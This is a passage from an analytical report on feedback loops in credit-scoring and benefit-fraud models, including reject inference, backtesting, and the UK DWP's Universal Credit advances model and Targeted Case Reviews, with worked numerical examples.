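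The method works less well for comparing a candidate model with the incumbent. In an example from an earlier section, the incumbent predicts a 20% risk of default for every refused applicant and the candidate predicts 10%, so the candidate is better only if fewer than 15% of them would default. If the lender draws the missing outcomes from the incumbent's scores, about 20% of them will be defaults, and the incumbent will look better whatever the true default rate is. The method can estimate a model's overall performance well and still favour the incumbent on the applicants the two models disagree about.

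Using refused applicants to train a model helped less than using them to evaluate one. A model fitted only to approved borrowers had a default rate of 23.9% on the random sample. Labelling every refused applicant a defaulter raised this to 31.4%, and most of the other standard methods barely changed it. The best result, 22.1%, came from a version of self-learning, in which a model labels the cases it is most confident about and the lender then retrains it on them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) proposed an earlier form. The newer version first discards the refused applicants least like any approved borrower, because a model's guesses about them are the least reliable. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that better evaluation is more promising. They estimate that using Bayesian evaluation to choose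 how many applicants to approve would raise profit by about 8%.

Random lending is expensive. The 1,967 random loans produced about 530 more defaults than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. For their profit estimates, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, based on American data. If the lender recovered nothing from defaulters, each extra default would cost it $440 in principal and interest. The random sample would then have cost about $234,000, or $119 per loan. Some borrowers will also have been left with debts they couldn't repay.

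Even then, the random loans fill only the gap in the candidate's offline risk, because the lender made them on its present terms.

### What backtesting can detect

In its 2026 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve expects banks to keep monitoring models in use. Much of this monitoring is backtesting, which compares past predictions with what later happened. Whether a backtest reveals a problem depends on what caused the problem.

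| Cause | What a backtest would show |
|---|---|
| Lenders stop collecting soft information | More defaults than predicted |
| The economy weakens | More defaults than predicted |
| High rates cause defaults, and the lender has refitted its model to the result | No error |
| The model refuses people who would have repaid | No error, because they have no outcomes |

A backtest would have worked for subprime mortgages, but slowly. A lender could not know the full two-year default rate on its 2004 loans until the end of 2006. By then it had also made its 2005 and 2006 loans, for which the prediction errors were much larger. Even when Rajan and colleagues refitted their models, they used data that no real lender would have had in time. To predict defaults on 2005 loans, they used two years of outcomes for 2004 loans, and most of those outcomes were still unknown at the start of 2005. Tracking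 early missed payments would have given a lender a faster but less complete warning.

A backtest gives the same result for the first two causes, though they call for different responses. If the economy has weakened, the lender might refit its model or train it on a wider range of conditions. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regressions more stable but did little for random forests. If loan officers have stopped gathering information about borrowers, refitting the model corrects the average prediction but doesn't recover that information. Rajan and colleagues needed comparisons that a routine backtest doesn't include to tell the causes apart, such as between loans with documented and undocumented income.

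The third row of the table shows the standard account of lending. Because the refitted model's predictions are accurate, the lender would have to vary its rates, as in the South African experiment, to discover that they cause some of the defaults.

Automation could also make lenders lose soft information, even if they keep their loans. Kiefer and Mayock describe how American rules have made it easier to issue a mortgage with little human judgement. In 2019, regulators began exempting mortgages of up to $400,000 from a full appraisal, up from $250,000. By one estimate, this raised the exempt share of regulated mortgages from 56% to 72%, and lenders can often use a statistical model to value the houses behind these loans. A lender that automates its decisions could also send a random sample of applications to a loan officer and record whom the officer would have refused. Comparing those applicants'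 later defaults with the model's predictions would show how much the officer's judgement still adds.

### Why researchers still simulate borrowers

Public credit datasets can't show how borrowers respond to a change of model. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that such a dataset is a snapshot taken under a single acceptance rule, with no repeated dealings with the same people. Experimenting on real applicants would mean using some rules that researchers expect to cause harm, which could break fair-lending laws. Researchers therefore assume a response, as in the simulation on Kaggle credit records described earlier. The Kenyan experiment is a rare exception, though it involved no loans.

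Palit and colleagues used census data to simulate a lending market. Applicants who repay a loan become wealthier, and groups that the lender often refuses gradually stop applying. The lender can then lose the data it needs to correct a mistake, because groups that stop applying produce no new records.

In one set of simulations, the lender tried to approve creditworthy people in two groups at equal rates. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender tried to equalise the groups' wealth instead, nearly everyone received a loan and the lender kept two-thirds of its maximum profit. These results depend on the simulations' invented rules. For example, each applicant's probability of default stayed fixed, so a loan on bad terms could never make anyone riskier.

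Small changes in how people are assumed to respond can reverse the ranking of two policies. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lenders that choose between a strict approval policy and one that is more generous to a disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying. The strict policy approves people with at least an 80% chance, and the generous one lowers the threshold to 78%. On existing records, the generous policy loses an average of 0.10 on each applicant with a 78% chance.

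Suppose these applicants return for a second loan, and those who defaulted fall below 78%, so the lender refuses them. We consider two possible effects of having repaid the first loan.

| Chance of repaying after one repaid loan | Profit on each second loan | Average profit per original applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| 79% | −0.05 | −0.039 |

The strict policy never lends to these people, so it earns nothing from them in either case. The generous policy is therefore better for the lender after deployment if a repaid loan raises the chance of repaying to 84%, and worse if the chance rises to only 79%. The records from before deployment are identical in both cases.

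Valdrighi and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to FICO scores, with assumed changes in a person's score after each repayment or default. They found that a lender that gave fairness only a small weight could have done at least as well on both profit and fairness by giving it more. The result depended on how much repayments raised scores compared with how much defaults lowered them. They also found that if the lender measures its loss by how accurately it classifies applicants, a fairer policy can look better because some people have become less likely to repay and are now easier to classify.

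## Benefit-fraud detection

A benefits agency pays most claims without a close check, so it mainly knows the outcomes of the claims it suspected. A lender has the opposite gap, because it learns how its approved loans turn out but not what would have happened to the ones it refused.

### How a review becomes a training label

A fraud model usually works in a loop:

1. The model gives each claim a risk score.
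2. The agency sends the claims with the highest scores to staff for review and pays the rest.
3. A reviewer examines the evidence and decides whether the claim is correct.
4. The agency records the decision, and later retrains the model to predict such decisions.

The label in the last step is a reviewer's finding, which is not the same as fraud. A claim may be wrong because the claimant lied or misread a question, or because the agency made a mistake. The reviewer may also mark a correct claim as wrong.

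Suppose an agency trains a model on all wrong claims, and complex claims, such as those from self-employed parents with irregular earnings, are often wrong but rarely fraudulent.

| Type of claim | Wrong per 100 claims | Honest mistakes | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Simple | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The model would send reviewers to the complex claims. They would find three times as many wrong claims there as among the simple ones, but less than half as much fraud.

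Reviewers' mistakes distort the recorded fraud rate most when fraud is rare. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly reject 2% of honest ones. In a group where 10% of claims are fraudulent, they reject 9.8%, so the recorded rate is almost right. In a group where 1% are fraudulent, they reject 2.8%, and about seven in ten of those rejections are mistakes. The first group's fraud rate is ten times the second's, but its recorded rate is only 3.5 times as high.

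### When fewer flagged claims turn out to be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and its model flags 10,000 of them. At launch, reviewers find that 15% of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 5% of a random sample of all claims. A year later, 8% of the flagged claims are wrong. A new random sample could then show either result in the last two rows.

| | Wrong among 10,000 flagged claims | Wrong among 90,000 other claims | Rate in the random sample |
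|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,500 (15%) | 3,500 (3.9%) | 5% |
| A year later, fewer wrong claims overall | 800 (8%) | 3,200 (3.6%) | 4% |
| A year later, as many wrong claims as before | 800 (8%) | 4,200 (4.7%) | 5% |

If the random rate has fallen to 4%, wrong claims have become rarer, as we would expect if the reviews deterred people. If it is still 5%, the wrong claims may have moved to cases the model doesn't flag, which is called displacement. This could happen because claimants learn which answers trigger a review and give different ones. An agency that looked only at flagged claims would see the same 8% either way.

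Even a fall in the fraud rate in the random sample doesn't show that the model caused it. The agency may have simplified its claim form that year, for example. To separate the two effects, it would need a comparison group, such as regions where it had not used the model.

The random sample also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%, the agency needs about 6,700 random reviews in each year. About 6,400 of the people reviewed each year would have made correct claims. With 1,000 reviews a year, the difference between the years would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the fall itself.

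If reviewers become more lenient, they will find fewer wrong claims in both groups, which can look like deterrence. The agency could check for this by mixing some of last year's files, unmarked, into this year's work.

### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment, and those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the 2024–25 financial year.

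The DWP used to verify people's circumstances face to face before paying an advance. It then opened online applications, and in 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The DWP then introduced several controls, including a machine-learning model that it has used since 2021 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

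*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record the DWP published in December 2025, describes a model that uses data from a new claim to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. The DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past advances. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them.

The DWP mixes these requests with others from a control group. Reviewers don't see the risk score and aren't told that a model selected the case. This is a strength, because a reviewer who knew the score might look harder for reasons to refuse, and so help to confirm the prediction. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a similar arrangement and concludes that the algorithm doesn't influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. But the score can still determine who gets a review, so if two people made equally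 doubtful requests, only the one with the high score might have to justify theirs.

The DWP counts a referral as correct if the reviewer refuses the advance, so an honest applicant who is wrongly refused counts as a success for the model. If the DWP uses that case in retraining, it also becomes a training example of fraud. The person can ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim. A successful second request might reveal the mistake, but the DWP's published analysis keeps only one randomly chosen request per claimant, so it can't show how often this happens.

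Outsiders can't tell how closely the retraining follows the loop described above. In particular, they can't tell whether the training data include the control cases, which would give the model examples of fraud that its predecessor missed. The DWP withheld its description of the training data, along with many other details, saying that publishing them could help fraudsters.

### What "2.9 times more effective" means

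The DWP reports in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that the model was 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random control sample. For the control, the department combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", then compared the refusal rate in this mixture with the rate among the model's high-risk referrals.

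The phrase "in equal proportions" leaves the calculation unclear. Let h be the refusal rate among high-risk requests and l the rate among low-risk ones. If the DWP had pooled equal numbers of each, the refusal rate in the mixture would be (h + l)/2, and the ratio would be

2h/(h + l)

This ratio can't exceed 2, however good the model is. A ratio of 2.9 therefore suggests that the DWP weighted the two parts or sampled the same fraction of each. Either method could make the sample resemble all the requests the model scored, which would make the comparison fair.

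The assessment gives the ratio without the two refusal rates used to calculate it. A ratio of 2.9 could mean that reviewers refuse 29% of high-risk requests and 10% of the random sample, or 2.9% and 1%. Of every 100 people referred, 71 would have their advance approved after the review in the first case and 97 in the second.

The ratio is also a poor measure of deterrence because it falls whether wrong claims become rarer or move elsewhere. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, it drops from 3 at launch to 2 a year later in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The DWP retrains its model after a significant drop in performance. If it measured performance by this ratio, it could replace a model because the model had worked, much like the hospital that withdrew extra care because its patients had become healthier.

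The two refusal rates for each year since 2021 would be much more informative. A falling rate in the random sample would be consistent with deterrence. If that rate held steady while the rate among referrals fell, that would suggest displacement. But the DWP doesn't use the random sample to measure how much fraud there is. Its permanent secretary (most senior official), Sir Peter Schofield, wrote to parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, in December 2025. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), he said the DWP had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. It infers the amount from wider statistics instead.

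### Small direct savings

Schofield's letter also says that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that reviewers refused. That is about 2,300 refusals a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25.

The DWP's estimate of the fraud itself is much larger and very uncertain. It put fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The midpoint fell by £22.5 million, but the ranges overlap so much that fraud could have risen, for example from £20 million to £60 million.

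If the middle figures are right, the model's direct savings, at most £1.7 million a year, account for little of the fall. Schofield wrote that the DWP's control improvements as a whole had indirectly prevented "a considerably larger volume and value of fraudulent advance claims". Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's colleagues that the small direct savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

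Counting refusals can't settle either argument. A control that deterred every fraudster would lead to no refusals and no direct savings, and so would a control that caught nobody. The DWP would need to know how many fraudulent requests people would have made without the model.

Leaving some requests unscored at random would not show whether the model deters people from applying. Applicants wouldn't know which group they were in, so anyone the model deterred would be missing from both. The DWP's privacy policy tells claimants that it may use artificial intelligence to process their data, which might deter people however well the model works. To measure deterrence, the DWP would have to vary what people believe about the checks, perhaps by announcing them in some regions before others.

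### Who gets referred

The fairness assessment compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often those referrals led to a refusal. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Rate of referral | Rate of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
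| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The DWP treats a group's results as a good sign if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. By this standard, the model works badly for older claimants. If it referred 1% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 and reviewers refused 30% of those, it would refer 2.8% of requests from people aged 55 to 65 and reviewers would refuse about 17% of those. An older applicant would be more than three times as likely as a younger one to be reviewed and then have the advance approved. The review usually causes only a short delay, with a median of one day for approved requests, but the assessment doesn't report how long the slowest cases took.

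The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, but referrals led to refusals at about the same rate in both groups. This would suggest that the model was about equally accurate for both groups only if refusals identified fraud accurately. Suppose 20 of every 100 referred UK nationals are fraudsters, compared with 12 of every 100 referred non-UK nationals. If reviewers refuse all the fraudsters, plus eight of every 100 referred non-UK nationals who are honest but can't produce the right documents in time, both refusal rates are 20%, and the model's lower accuracy for non-UK nationals is hidden.

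The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and saw some of the DWP's confidential data. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA reports that it closed the inquiry after assurances that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor. The model could produce the higher referral rate without using nationality, because other facts about a claim may differ between UK and non-UK nationals.

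The assessment covers age but no other characteristic that equality law protects, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the DWP's optional questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

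The DWP adds that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like an honest one from a particular group. One person's strategic adaptation can therefore harm others. Suppose a gang invents claimants in their fifties, and the model learns to refer requests from people of that age. The gang can switch to inventing younger people, but real applicants in their fifties will face extra reviews until the DWP retrains the model.

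The DWP planned to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Retraining on more recent refusals would correct the model where reviewers' decisions are accurate, but would reproduce any mistakes the reviewers make consistently.

### A million reviews of existing claims

The DWP also checks people who already receive Universal Credit. It began Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find claims at risk of being incorrect, and its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the results for the first three years.

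| Financial year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

The overall figure of 21% includes honest mistakes and people who received too little, as well as fraud. It describes only the claims the DWP chose to review, so it doesn't apply to Universal Credit as a whole.

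The fall from 32% to 20% is not good evidence of deterrence either. The DWP did 38 times as many reviews in the third year as in the first, so it may have run out of the claims most likely to be wrong. It was also aiming for nearly 6,000 reviewers, and new staff may miss more errors. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that the programme began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. Moving on to riskier claims would by itself have raised the share, so this change may have partly offset the other influences.

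People can easily confuse the 21%, which is a share of claims, with two other official figures that are shares of spending. Schofield gives the rate of fraud and error in Universal Credit as 9.7%, and the DWP's figure for fraud across all benefits is 2.2%. If an agency pays £1,000 on each of 100 claims and 21 of those payments are £100 too high, 21% of the claims are wrong but only 2.1% of the money is.

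The savings also depend on how long the DWP assumes each overpayment would have continued without a review, because it counts those future payments as savings. It credits the three years of reviews with saving £1,168 million, but only £581 million of that fell within the three years. If claimants would have corrected some of the errors themselves, or the DWP would have found them anyway, the true savings are smaller. Schofield also had to correct his evidence to parliament that the programme delivered about £7 for every £1 at first. This was only what the DWP had "initially expected".

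The government has nevertheless extended the reviews to 2031, as PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports. It has also added similar reviews for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes.

### Testing a model for choosing reviews

In November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department said staff would make all the decisions.

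This is a step towards using models on existing claims as well as on advances. The DWP had earlier piloted models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which covers an NAO report. The Public Accounts Committee later concluded that the DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

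A live test can show whether the model finds more incorrect claims than the DWP's present method, if reviewers don't know which method chose each case. Adding some randomly chosen claims would show how many incorrect claims both methods miss. But a short test covers only the first row of the earlier table, before claimants have had time to respond. If 30% of the claims selected by the model were incorrect, compared with 20% under the present method, the DWP couldn't assume that the advantage would last.

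If the DWP trains the model on every incorrect claim, the model may rank complicated claims above fraudulent ones. That might be reasonable for a programme meant to correct both overpayments and underpayments, but it would be a poor way to find fraud.

### The national fraud rate

In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and how many of those referrals officials had upheld. The DWP replied that it didn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and so gave no referral or outcome rates, even for advances. Its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), is compatible with the advances model only if a review before payment doesn't count as a fraud investigation.

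The DWP added that benefit fraud stood at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22, and that this "demonstrates that the Department has strong controls in place". The national estimates come largely from reviews of randomly chosen claims, so they are much better evidence of the amount of fraud than the results of Targeted Case Reviews. The share of reviewed claims found incorrect also fell, so the British figures look roughly like the second row of the earlier table, where wrong claims become rarer overall.

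But the DWP has no comparison group, and it measured the fall in fraud from the worst year. Fraud may have peaked during the pandemic because of emergency conditions, in which case it would have fallen afterwards even without new controls. The DWP also hired more investigators, expanded its reviews and introduced new controls over the same period. The fall is consistent with deterrence, but the DWP can't tell from it how much any one control contributed. The model's effect would be especially hard to isolate, because its referrals lead reviewers to refuse only about 2,300 advances a year.

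### Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The city had trained the model on more than 12,000 past investigations, but had not chosen all of those cases at random. Non-random selection can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in each of two districts. If officials investigated people at random in one district and only after a tip-off in the other, they might find 10% wrong in the first and 40% in the second. A model trained on these records would rate the second district as four times as risky, and the city would then send more investigators there.

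Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, for new welfare applications. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the city reweighted the training data to reduce the difference. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, which journalists described in detail in 2025, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Such a correction may fail on new applications even if applicants don't change their behaviour in response to the model, because those applications can differ from the past investigations used for training.

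Sweden's social insurance agency has better data for evaluation. It used a model to choose which claims from parents staying home with a sick child to investigate, and also investigated some claims at random. Journalists obtained data on about 6,000 investigations from 2017, of which about 1,000 were random. They used the random cases to estimate how often people with correct claims came under suspicion, and found that this happened more often to women than to men. Rotterdam's records don't allow a reliable estimate, because the city knew too little about people it had no reason to investigate. Separating deterrence from displacement would require at least two years of random reviews.

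### Eligible people who stop claiming

Reviews may also discourage eligible people from claiming a benefit, and those people won't appear in an agency's records of claims. In the earlier example, an agency had 100,000 claims, of which 5% were wrong. If reviews deterred 1,000 of the 5,000 people making wrong claims and 9,500 of the 95,000 people making correct ones, 4.5% of the claims in the random sample would be wrong. The agency would see an improvement, although it had deterred more than nine eligible people for each wrong claim it prevented.

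If the reviews deterred only eligible people, the rate would rise to 5.5%. The agency might conclude that fraud was increasing and add reviews, which could drive away more eligible people.

The measured responses to benefit rules are mostly changes in the answers people give. The earlier examples from Indonesia and Colombia show that people or local officials change what they report when they know or suspect how a programme uses the information. These studies don't show how many people a fraud model deters, or how many of those people are eligible.

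In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) present the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews, based on interviews with 22 people who had been through one. They argue that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. Interviews like these can show why a review might put someone off claiming, but not how many people it puts off, because the sample is small and everyone in it had claimed.

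Mistakes by one agency could also affect how people see other agencies. Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the NAO criticised HMRC, the UK's tax authority, in June 2026 for errors in its campaign against Child Benefit fraud. A parent who hears about such errors might hesitate to claim Universal Credit, though the reports don't establish that anyone did.

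None of the DWP figures above measures this effect. The fairness assessment covers only people who asked for an advance, so it leaves out anyone who needed the money but didn't ask for fear of being accused of fraud. The DWP could learn something about people who asked and then gave up by comparing how often reviewed applicants and similar unreviewed applicants claimed again. To measure the effect on people who never asked, it would have to use surveys or tax records to estimate who is eligible, then compare the share of them who claim in areas where reviews began at different times.
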